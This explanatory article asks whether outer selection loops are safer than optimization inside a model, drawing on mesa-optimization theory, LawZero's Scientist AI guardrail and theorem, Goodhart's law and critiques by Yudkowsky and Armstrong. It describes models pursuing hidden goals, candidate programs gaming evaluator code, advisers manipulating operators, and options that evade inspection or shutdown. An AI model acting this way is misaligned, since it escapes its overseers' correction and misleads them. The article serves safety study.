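# Is it safer to put optimization in an outer selection loop than inside the model?

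## What does it mean for optimization to sit outside a model?

Optimization is a search through possible options for ones that score well on some measure, as when a route planner searches over roads for a short journey. In an AI system built around a trained model (a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts), the search can happen inside the model, if training produces one that pursues a goal. It can also happen outside, in separate software that rates the model's proposals and keeps the best. Outer optimization is this second arrangement, which works on the model's outputs and leaves its weights unchanged. Some AI safety researchers hope that it avoids the danger of a model with hidden aims that nobody gave it. Others doubt that it does, or think the danger moves into whatever does the rating.

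### One hospital, two ways to get a plan

Suppose a hospital's managers want to shorten waiting times. They have a language model that can write plans and a program that predicts the average wait the hospital's records would show if staff carried out a given plan.

The managers can use the pair by asking the model for many plans and keeping the one with the lowest predicted wait. The model is then the *sampler*, which proposes candidate outputs, and the prediction program is the *scorer*, which rates each candidate (a scorer can also be a learned model or a person). The *selection criterion* is what the scorer measures, here the predicted recorded wait. The *selection loop* is the procedure, a few lines of ordinary code, that draws the plans, passes them to the scorer and keeps the winner. This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so if the managers repeat the original request the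 next morning, the model will produce evening clinics, reminder texts and everything else with the same probabilities as before. Those probabilities, before any selection, are its *base distribution*.

The other way is to train the model on the score by reinforcement learning. The model writes plans, the scorer rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring plans more likely. This cycle repeats many times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version chatbot developers use, in which the scorer is a learned model of human preferences. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since heavy training may otherwise produce a model that exploits flaws in the scorer. After training, the managers can switch the scorer off and get a plan with a low predicted wait from a single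 request.

Both runs use the same scorer and may produce the same winning plan. As Liu and colleagues put it, selection uses the scorer "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Reranking doesn't change the model, whereas training changes its weights, and nobody wrote down what the new weights compute. The model may have learned a stock of proposals that tend to score well. It may now work out what a plan would do and steer towards low recorded waits. Or it may steer towards something that merely went along with low recorded waits during training, such as keeping the number of registered patients down. That last possibility is a *hidden goal*, an aim that a model pursues though nobody specified it, and that its outputs need not reveal.

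### The two common loops

The simplest selection loop is *best-of-n*. It draws n candidates from the sampler, scores each one, and keeps only the candidate with the highest score (for the hospital, the lowest predicted wait). There is one round, and no candidate influences any other.

This works better than its crudeness suggests. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried it on nine mathematical problems. One of them asks for circles packed into a unit square, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The model writes a program that outputs positions and radii, and a checker confirms that the packing is legal and adds up the radii. With 20 dollars of model calls per problem, drawing programs independently and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a far more elaborate system, on four of the nine. (They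 could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact count deserves little weight.)

ShinkaEvolve belongs to the other common family, the evolutionary loop, in which the winners of one round seed the next. An early example was FunSearch, in which Google DeepMind (2023) paired a pretrained language model with an automated evaluator, or scorer. Its successor is AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists the task instructions, starting program and evaluator that a person must supply before a run. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), describes the cycle that follows.

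1. The loop takes some of the better-scoring programs from a stored population and puts them in the model's prompt.
2. The model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each version and gives it a number.
4. The higher-scoring versions join the population, and the loop goes back to step 1.

For the hospital, this means showing the model the best plans from the last round, with their predicted waits, and asking for a better one. The weights stay fixed, but the new prompt changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. Best-of-n can only choose among plans sampled from the original request, whereas an evolutionary loop can reach, in small steps, a plan that the model would almost never have written from that request. AlphaEvolve also keeps its population varied so that one early success does not displace all the other candidates.

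It isn't obvious how much of the benefit comes from building new programs from the highest-scoring ones. Gideoni and colleagues also tried a loop of several rounds that showed the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run without crashing, regardless of score. That loop matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. Newer designs give the model more to do between evaluations. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a persistent agent designs and runs its own experiments on a candidate program before the next evaluation, and the system matches its rivals' final quality with far fewer evaluations.

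### Selecting outputs, selecting models, searching inside a model

Training is also a kind of selection, so people can easily mean different things by the word. Best-of-n selects one plan from several that a model has produced. Training selects among settings of the model's weights, moving towards those whose outputs score well on average. Both differ from a search that a trained model runs itself while it composes an answer.

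The standard vocabulary for that last case comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. They call a training algorithm, which searches over weights, the *base optimizer*. If the model it finds also searches, that model is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"). The base optimizer works towards the base objective, which programmers choose. The mesa-optimizer works towards its own mesa-objective, which nobody chooses directly; it is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

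By this definition, the hospital's selection loop is an optimizer because it searches over plans using an explicit score, but the sampler inside it may not be. Whether the system is optimizing therefore depends on whether "the system" means the sampler alone or the sampler with its loop.

Why would training ever produce a model that searches? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, and the model will face N different situations, each needing its own solution. If the model does x bits of search for itself in each situation, and producing a model that can do this costs training f(x) bits, then each situation receives

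(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks, because training has to spread its effort over more cases, while x stays whole. Tic-tac-toe has few situations, and fixed rules play it perfectly. A model that must write plans for thousands of hospitals, each with its own bottleneck, has more to gain from working out each case on the spot. This is theory, with simplifying assumptions that its inventors admit to, and the 2019 paper did not set out to demonstrate the effect in a real system.

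A mismatch between the two objectives can go unnoticed for a long time. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave the example of a model trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a model that learned "get to the end" would act differently from one that learned "get to the arrow". But the two behave identically throughout training, so observing them there can't distinguish them. Similarly, the hospital model that learned to keep registrations down looks excellent until someone moves it to a hospital that registers every patient automatically, where it might start proposing that family doctors refer fewer people.

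Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to the paper that he did not accept search as the dividing line, and split optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any option, get feedback and try another, and only the final choice counts. A filter that accepts some items and rejects others does one round of selection, while natural selection does many and is much more powerful. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and every step counts. Many systems are both. A chess program selects each move by comparing many hypothetical ones, but it is also a control process because every move it plays in the real game counts.

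The hospital also uses both selection and control. Comparing plans by their predicted waits is selection. Running the hospital under the chosen plan is control, because the hospital can't repeat this July with the same patients under another plan. In Demski's terms, the search can do only as well as its model of the world allows, but how good the result is depends on its actual consequences.

He also points out that the 2019 definition excludes controllers that don't search. A plant has no explicit target inside it and compares no alternatives, yet it does complicated things in complicated surroundings. A trained model could steer steadily towards fewer registrations in the same way, which is why the definition of a hidden goal above does not mention search. Demski offers the split as a loose grouping, without a formal definition, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

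The output can be an optimizer too. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that themselves search for a mathematical object, each within a fixed time limit, so that one slow call to the language model could set off a fast search through millions of possibilities. That search runs in code on a page, outside the model's weights, and the evaluator fixes what it gets credit for. (The evolved programs were still hard to interpret, as the paper concedes.)

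### When the scorer measures the wrong thing

Suppose the hospital's records start counting a patient's wait on the day a clerk registers the request for care. The sampler proposes four plans, with these invented figures:

| Plan | Predicted recorded wait | Wait since the patient first asked for care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evening clinics | 33 days | 35 days |
| One shared queue for all surgeons | 29 days | 31 days |
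| Text reminders to cut missed appointments | 36 days | 38 days |
| Registration by telephone only, 9 to 10 on weekday mornings | 21 days | 60 days |

The telephone plan wins because the scorer computes the middle column. It scores well because the records omit the weeks patients spend failing to get through. The middle column is a *proxy score*, which is what the scorer measures, and the right-hand column stands for the *true value*, which is what people want. The two move together for the other three plans, so a manager who had seen only those would have had no reason to doubt the score.

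*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about the British government's attempt to control inflation through money-supply targets. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) quote his original statement that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" and apply it to waiting-time targets in English hospitals.

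Something similar to the telephone plan has happened in real life. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) found 1,700 veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the hospital system's electronic waiting list, so their recorded wait had not begun. About 400 of them had called a helpline, whose staff took down their details for others to add to the list later. In a sample of 226 appointments, the official data showed an average wait of 24 days, but the inspectors found an average of 115. Recorded waits were among the factors in local leaders' awards and pay rises, though at the time of this interim report the inspectors had not yet determined whether anyone had deliberately left names off the list.

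A measure used as a target can be partly distorted and still do some good. English hospitals that were required to see emergency patients within four hours sometimes kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but a survey of patients put the figure at 77 per cent. Some of the improvement still looks real. Bevan and Hood cite a government audit which found that patients were spending less time in emergency departments and that satisfaction had risen.

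Goodhart's law is usually explained with people who change their conduct because they know a number will judge them. A selection loop can produce the same effect even if the sampler has no interest in the recorded wait and no notion that a scorer exists. If the sampler produces the telephone plan just once among many honest ones, the loop will select it because it scores highest. AlphaEvolve's users have seen this in practice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports candidate programs that raised their score by returning a type of data that the evaluation code did not expect.

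The two risks to compare are an error in the selection criterion and a hidden goal in the model. Hubinger and colleagues call the corresponding problems in training outer alignment and inner alignment. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what programmers intend and the objective they specify, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the one the model ends up with. The telephone plan is an outer alignment failure, and it can win in either of the hospital's two runs because both use the same scorer. With a hidden goal, the managers could fix the scorer completely, counting every day from the patient's first call, and still have a model that pursues a different objective and scores well as long as that objective happens to agree with the scorer's.

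## Why might a goal in an external scorer be safer than a goal in the model?

People write the goal in an external scorer, so they can read it and change it. When the telephone plan wins, the hospital's managers can open the scorer, find that it doesn't count the weeks before registration, and add them. If a trained model has come to favour fewer registrations, that aim isn't written in any line of code, and the managers may not know to look for it.

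Researchers who favour outer optimization also argue that if ordinary code does the goal-seeking, developers never need to reward the model for getting things done. They think there is little reason to expect a model trained without such rewards to develop aims at all. LawZero, a Montréal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the fullest version of this argument in its design for a Scientist AI, but the idea is older than LawZero.

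### Two versions from 2019

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, training can favor a model that searches. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on the same paper, suggests that programmers could weaken this pressure by supplying the search themselves. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a fixed procedure that Go and chess programs use to try out sequences of moves and follow up the promising ones. Hard-coding such a search "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers", the post says, because the model has less searching left to do.

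Suppose that finding a good hospital plan takes 30 bits of optimization, which means narrowing the options to about one in a billion. A loop that keeps the best of about 1,000 drafts supplies 10 of those bits, so the model needs to supply only the other 20.

The 2019 suggestion is hedged and narrower than it may seem. The loop has to run during training, because adding one to a finished model can't undo what training has already produced. Training must also stop rewarding further improvement at some point, or a model that searches will keep its advantage however many bits of optimization the loop adds. The suggestion also divides the work differently from the hospital example. Programmers write the search and the model supplies the objective, so if training gives the model a wrong objective, the search will optimize for it.

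The post also proposes keeping each system's task narrow and building many separate AI services instead of one general system. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops this approach into a full account of advanced AI. In his account, the functions that develop new abilities are "explicit, exposed" in separate components that engineers can test one at a time. He argues against the picture in which these functions are "implicit, hidden" inside a single opaque agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Building new services is itself a service, so the services together can be as capable as that agent.

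Drexler also argues that people can benefit from clever machines without handing over decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. It can list every plan that no other plan beats on cost, benefit and risk together, which doesn't require a single ranking of possible futures.

Safety also depends on what developers optimize the advice for. If they reward an adviser for the results it gets, they also reward it for persuading the managers, because a good plan gets no results unless someone adopts it. Scoring each plan by what would happen if the managers adopted it removes this incentive. The hospital's scorer already works this way, since it predicts what the wait would be if staff carried out the plan.

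He expects strong optimization for a bounded task to make a component safer by leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But he acknowledges that some combinations of components could behave unexpectedly, and that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. He offers no theorem to support his book's argument about how to organize AI development, though LawZero has tried to provide one.

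### How a model could acquire aims nobody gave it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases LawZero's case on how developers train today's models. In its account, language models first learn to continue text that people wrote. People write with purposes, so a model that imitates them well may pick up their drives, including self-preservation. Developers then reward the model for answers that human evaluators like. This favours answers for their effect on the reader, and flattery can have that effect as easily as accuracy. Bengio and colleagues call the danger *implicit agency*, their term for the hidden goal.

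*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program that sorts images by how well the labels fit the data isn't, but it would become slightly goal-directed if its programmers made one label count double. The paper argues that losing control of an AI takes all three pillars, so removing one would deal with most of the risk. The Scientist AI it proposes keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances and tries to eliminate the goals.

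Its central component is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The predictor is therefore a scorer, and several design features are meant to keep it from having goals.

Before training, software rewrites the data so that the predictor can distinguish facts from people's claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. Only direct measurements, computations and proofs are entered as plain facts. The predictor then has to explain why people say what they say and estimate, among other things, whether their claims are true. If this works, training on text by a thousand writers who fear death gives the predictor evidence about those writers without pushing it to write like them. For the same reason, the full design starts from random weights rather than an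 existing language model.

Each question also has one correct answer, the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that results from starting with a broad prior that favours simple theories and updating it on all the data. A predictor that comes close to the posterior has almost no freedom to choose an answer for the effects it would have. Contradictory questions are the exception, because conditioning on something impossible means dividing zero by zero, so any answer would pass. The designers want the system to reject such questions.

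Finally, the predictor is stateless. It starts afresh on each query and keeps no record of earlier ones, which makes it hard to carry out a scheme over time. (*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* likewise lists the ability to save and recall information among the things that favour learned search.)

The predictor only rates proposals, so something else must generate them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) pair it with a generator of hypotheses and arguments. They allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator checks them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. In his conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes the same arrangement for AI agents in general,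 with the predictor rejecting their dangerous outputs.

In the hospital example, the arrangement might therefore still be safe if the sampler had a hidden goal, but not if the scorer did. The scorer rates every plan, so a hidden goal of keeping registrations down could bias every rating. LawZero therefore focuses on showing that a learned scorer can be free of goals.

### Training that ignores consequences

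*Consequence-invariant training* never rewards or selects a model for the consequences of its deployed outputs, whether real or predicted. Bengio and colleagues require this of every part of training, including the choice among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

Developers could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose LawZero lent two checkpoints to the hospital and, after a year, kept the one whose forecasts were more accurate. This could reward a checkpoint for influencing what it predicts, even though it looks like a fair test of honesty. For example, a forecast that a clinic will close may lead its nurses to look for other jobs, which helps to close it, and the forecast would then count as accurate. Repeated over many rounds, this selection would favour predictors that make the world easier to predict. Under the rule, developers compare checkpoints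 only on data they already had. They may add what happened at the hospital to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The predictor may still forecast consequences, and would be useless as a safety check if it couldn't. Training penalizes it for giving a probability that differs from the honest one, but never because the outcome was bad.

Training a predictor on a fixed dataset should keep goals out of it. Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult, harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. Random errors almost never bring such an outcome about, and finding it reliably takes a search guided by some signal of getting closer. Reinforcement learning on real-world results supplies that signal. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't, so a predictor that could steer the world towards the harmful outcome would have to arise by accident.

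They also state the rule mathematically, using swaps of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as switching heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped version alike. Such a swap changes only which outcomes come about, so a training process that preferred certain outcomes would treat the two differently.

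Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast can set the chance of moving up anywhere between one in four and three in four. The swap exchanges up and down. A predictor that respects the swap can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on one side of zero must match a pull towards −5 on the other. It can still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that it would be hard to check for the property by watching a system from outside, and that the exact relation between the mathematical rule and the plain one needs more work.

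### Where the goals go instead

To choose a plan for the hospital, a system needs a goal somewhere. In LawZero's design, the choosing happens in a *scaffold*, ordinary code that surrounds the model, calls it, chooses among its outputs and acts on them. The scaffold may take consequences into account, mainly through a *guardrail*, which withholds an output when its predicted harm passes a threshold.

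The rule works as follows. People specify a harm. For each output, the predictor estimates the probability of that harm twice, once supposing that the system releases the output and once supposing that it withholds it. The guardrail converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts:

rise in risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

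A fall counts as zero. If the rise reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the output.

Suppose the harm is that ten or more patients become seriously ill this year because they can't get an appointment, and the predictor gives it a 2 per cent chance if the hospital changes nothing (all figures here are invented). With one shared queue for surgeons, the chance is 2.2 per cent, a rise of 0.10 in log-odds. With registration by telephone only, it is 6 per cent, a rise of 1.14. If α is 0.5, the guardrail blocks the telephone plan and the loop picks the shared queue, which has the next lowest recorded wait. The waiting-time scorer is as faulty as before, but a separate estimate has prevented its worst mistake. This worked only because somebody had described the right harm. Bengio and colleagues treat how to choose that harm as a hard question of values and leave it open.

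Scaffolds make other choices besides a guardrail's, such as which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to publish. If a predictor publishes a 20 per cent chance that a new clinic will survive the year, staff may leave and make that forecast correct, but a forecast of 80 per cent could also be correct, because staff may stay if it is published. Honesty alone can't determine which to publish, and a predictor free to choose would have a way to influence the world. The 2026 paper therefore gives the choice to the scaffold and requires that every selection step outside the predictor follow "explicit, audited criteria". Its examples of acceptable criteria are accuracy on fixed data, calibration (whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time) and a lower predicted probability of harm.

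All of these measure accuracy or safety rather than a practical result such as shorter waits. The rule "Pick the plan with the lowest predicted recorded wait" is explicit, and an auditor could check that the loop follows it, but the loop would still pick the telephone plan unless the guardrail stopped it.

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues does describe a loop with a task, which is choosing scientific experiments.

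1. From the data so far, the system forms several competing theories and gives each a probability.
2. A generator proposes experiments, and proposes an experiment more often the more information it should give about which theory is right.
3. A guardrail removes dangerous or unethical experiments.
4. People carry out or simulate the rest, and the results join the data.

The criterion in step 2 is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce uncertainty about the theories. Suppose the hospital's long waits are due either to missed appointments or to a shortage of surgeons, and the two theories are equally likely. The staff could send reminder texts for a month. If waits would then fall with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which theory is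 right. Counting the chairs in the waiting room would gain nothing, because the result would be the same under both theories.

This outer optimization is milder than the hospital's. The loop is optimized only for gaining knowledge, people run the experiments, and the generator samples from the informative ones without always choosing the highest-scoring one. The predictor itself has no goal. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and takes no action to find out which is right.

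Even so, the loop is only partly external, because the criterion shapes the generator's weights, though not the predictor's. The generator is a neural network, and developers would train it to favour informative experiments, using a second network that estimates the information gain from simulated theories and results. The 2025 proposal also warns against experiments that get their information by tampering with its source, and would bar the generator from proposing them.

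### The theorem

Training involves chance, such as in the random starting weights and the order of the data, so it could produce any of an enormous number of predictors. The central result of the 2026 paper is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, behind its own guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. A_safe applies to the whole deployment, while α applies to each output. To exceed A_safe, a predictor would normally have to underestimate the harm on many queries where the guardrail should have intervened, and keep doing so across different users.

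Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. Everything in a band is about equally inaccurate. The theorem states that at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of predictors in any band that are dangerous when the weights are random, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

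By assumption, the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most C_bad times what it was before, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. As the paper acknowledges, this is simple algebra once one grants that C_bad exists. The main question is whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

### Are the two factors small?

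For R_shell, the paper gives the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Gradually harming 100 users might take 100 risky replies to each, and the predictor would have to pass all 10,000 as safe. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes them all is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

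Bengio and colleagues present that figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't rely on independence. Without independence, though, a single general fault, such as rating flattery of lonely people as harmless, would lead a predictor to pass thousands of the replies. Such a predictor would be about as rare as that one fault.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. A predictor answers a vast number of possible queries, so it can be wrong in a vast number of directions, and a given harm depends on relatively few of them. If a predictor's errors point in a random direction, the chance that they concentrate on those few shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. According to the appendix, this exponential advantage can collapse if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss, because many predictors in a band may then share them.

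Consequence-invariance supports the case for a small C_bad, though it has no part in the algebra. It makes it plausible that training doesn't target dangerous predictors, because no signal points towards them and only an accidental link could make them more common. The formal requirement is only that C_bad be finite, which is a weak condition. In the example above, if every training run produced a dangerous predictor, C_bad could be a billion, and the theorem would still hold with a limit of 1.

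There are arguments on both sides about how accidental such a link would be. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour compact solutions, and a general search procedure is a compact way to handle many cases. They also suspect that a system reasoning about how people pursue goals could reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. A predictor of harm to patients constantly has to reason about people. The 2025 proposal argues from simplicity to the opposite conclusion. A hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten bits of agenda make it 1,024 times less likely. Planning also takes computation that the predictor needs for its forecasts.

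Both arguments could be right, since a compact search procedure may help with prediction while giving it a harmful aim adds complexity. The amount of added complexity would then matter, but neither side has quantified it.

Measurement won't settle this question soon. According to the 2026 paper, nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. The paper proposes that researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

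A simpler fallback argument doesn't need the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the predictor will be too. This argument doesn't establish how much computation is enough, or whether predictors used before then are safe. It also requires the posterior to be safe over a whole deployment, which the guardrail doesn't guarantee, because small risks from many outputs can add up to a large one.

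### What the case leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the honest posterior, so it covers only hazards that the data reveal. If nothing in the data suggests that telephone registration keeps sick people from getting care, an honest predictor will underrate the harm and the guardrail will let the plan through. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their argument, along with misuse by people and data that someone has chosen to steer the result.

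No one has yet built the full system. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. In the nearer term, the 2025 proposal would adapt existing language models as guardrails, which loses the protection that training from random weights is supposed to provide.

The most important exclusion for outer optimization is the scaffold around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary of the case, says that the case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is now researching. The 2025 proposal warns that outside code can turn the predictor into an agent. If the hospital put a Scientist AI in its selection loop, the theorem would bear on whether the predictor skews its estimates to serve a goal of its own, but it would not cover the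 loop's instruction to find the shortest recorded wait.

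## Why do some researchers think moving the search outside changes little, or makes things worse?

Even if every prediction were honest, the hospital's loop would still be searching for short recorded waits. Some researchers think this search is the dangerous part, because a strong enough search for plans that change the world will find harmful ones, whether it runs in a model's weights or in a few lines of ordinary code. Others think running the search outside the model is worse, because searching for high scores also selects for plans that fool the scorer.

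### A search with no mind in it

The simplest version of this worry involves no AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. The pump contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it for heads and tosses a coin will see heads, because the machine undoes every run that comes up tails.

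The rule can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the machine resets 99 per cent of the runs that end in heads and 1 per cent of those that end in tails. Only 1 in 100 of the heads runs survives, against 99 in 100 of the tails runs, so the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the chance of seeing an outcome is proportional to

ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

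This is a selection loop in which physics is the sampler, the ordinary probabilities of events are the base distribution, and the reset rule is the scorer.

In the story, the pump's owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while his mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he uses her photograph to identify her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

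The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to reset. The pump should therefore avoid outcomes that would upset him, but it also favours futures in which he can't press the button, such as one where a burning beam crushes him as he reaches for it. Managers who made their own veto part of the hospital's score would face a milder version of this problem, because the loop would favour plans they don't veto, including plans whose harm they fail to notice.

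Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to clarify that he meant the story to show how much information a safe wish has to contain, not that an AI couldn't understand human values. The owner also cares about his mother's health and state of mind, and would prefer that the family dog survive. A distance formula leaves out nearly all of this. A learned scorer could capture far more of it, so the story is stronger evidence against crude selection criteria than against selection itself.

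The pump also selects from every physically possible future, including gas explosions, while the hospital's loop can select only from plans that a language model might write. Most of those plans resemble things people have proposed before, which gives some protection. Much of the disagreement is about whether that protection lasts when the task is hard.

### When the machine only gives advice

An obvious precaution is to let the machine suggest plans and leave the acting to people. This design got the name *tool AI* in a 2012 debate. It was modeled on Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Written as a program, a tool AI predicts the outcome of every possible action, rates each outcome by what the user asked for, and displays the best action with an explanation. The hospital's loop works the same way, except that it searches a few thousand drafts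 instead of every conceivable plan.

No computer can check every possible plan, so a sampler has to choose which ones to try. The Rubik's Cube shows how hard this can be. Anyone can score a solution by counting its moves, but researchers took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. If finding a cure for a disease is similarly hard, the sampler has to be capable of original research, which makes it harder to be sure that it has no aims of its own.

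Explaining the winning plan also creates problems. A doctor can't tell from reading a proposed DNA sequence whether the resulting protein will fold as predicted. Developers could score the explanations too, perhaps by how closely the reader's beliefs match what then happens. But suppose a patient asks such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the output is that death is certain and near. If the patient gives up and dies, that output scores well because the patient's belief was accurate, the disease is gone, and the treatment cost nothing.

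Critics of tool AI offered this as an example of what might go wrong, without claiming that it would. They also acknowledged that an adviser unable to rewrite itself avoids one set of problems and might be the best design available.

### Worlds that pass inspection

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, asks what happens when people inspect the options before choosing one. He first imagines an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. It designs a *siren world*, which the inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering in details they will never reach. This world would still be possible without the AI, so a search for the world that best passes inspection could find it even though nobody designed it.

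Siren worlds may be rare, because hiding their suffering takes extra machinery. Armstrong worries more about what he calls *marketing worlds*, which rank at the top because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, even though they contain no hidden evil. He compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets that can display any feeling on demand. If the inspectors measure apparent happiness, the puppet world will rank higher. Adding more checks doesn't help much, since the search will then favour whatever passes all of them.

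Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Suppose one world in a billion is a marketing world (an invented figure). A search through a thousand random worlds then has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, while a search through a trillion would find about a thousand. But Armstrong guesses that finding a good world at random would take at least a trillion tries, so he prefers other limits, such as taking the first acceptable world or searching only among options that people already understand. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2^25, or about 33 million, possible futures, and he thinks a marketing world is unlikely to be among so few.

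The hospital's managers could likewise list ten familiar measures, such as evening clinics and reminder texts, and let the loop choose among the 1,024 combinations. Telephone-only registration could win only if someone had put it on the list. Armstrong's one strict condition is that no option may itself be a system that optimizes for passing inspection, so the list could not include "let an AI redesign the booking system to improve the figures."

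### Is the danger in the work?

Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky debated this at length in writing in 2021. Ngo suggested that a system might make excellent plans without being much of an agent, for instance if it only wrote them down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He argued that if a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes the sequence into an email. In his view, any sufficiently strong search for a path through time to an unlikely result is dangerous, whatever carries it out.

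Ngo then described a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan that would work there, but doesn't try to bring anything about in the situation it is actually in. Drexler's rule of scoring each plan as if the managers had already adopted it is close to this. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner might be somewhat safer, but doubted that training would reliably produce one. He also called it "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical and carry out the plan.

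Ngo asked whether training could at least get the system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought the 1 per cent would be lethal in a system capable of designing molecular machines, unless it was too little to complete a single thought about killing the operators. He also doubted that an AI would sort its options into engineering and manipulation, since both are just outputs that lead to results. Ngo expected only a rough division, which training might produce much as evolution gave people a rough division between moving about and thinking.

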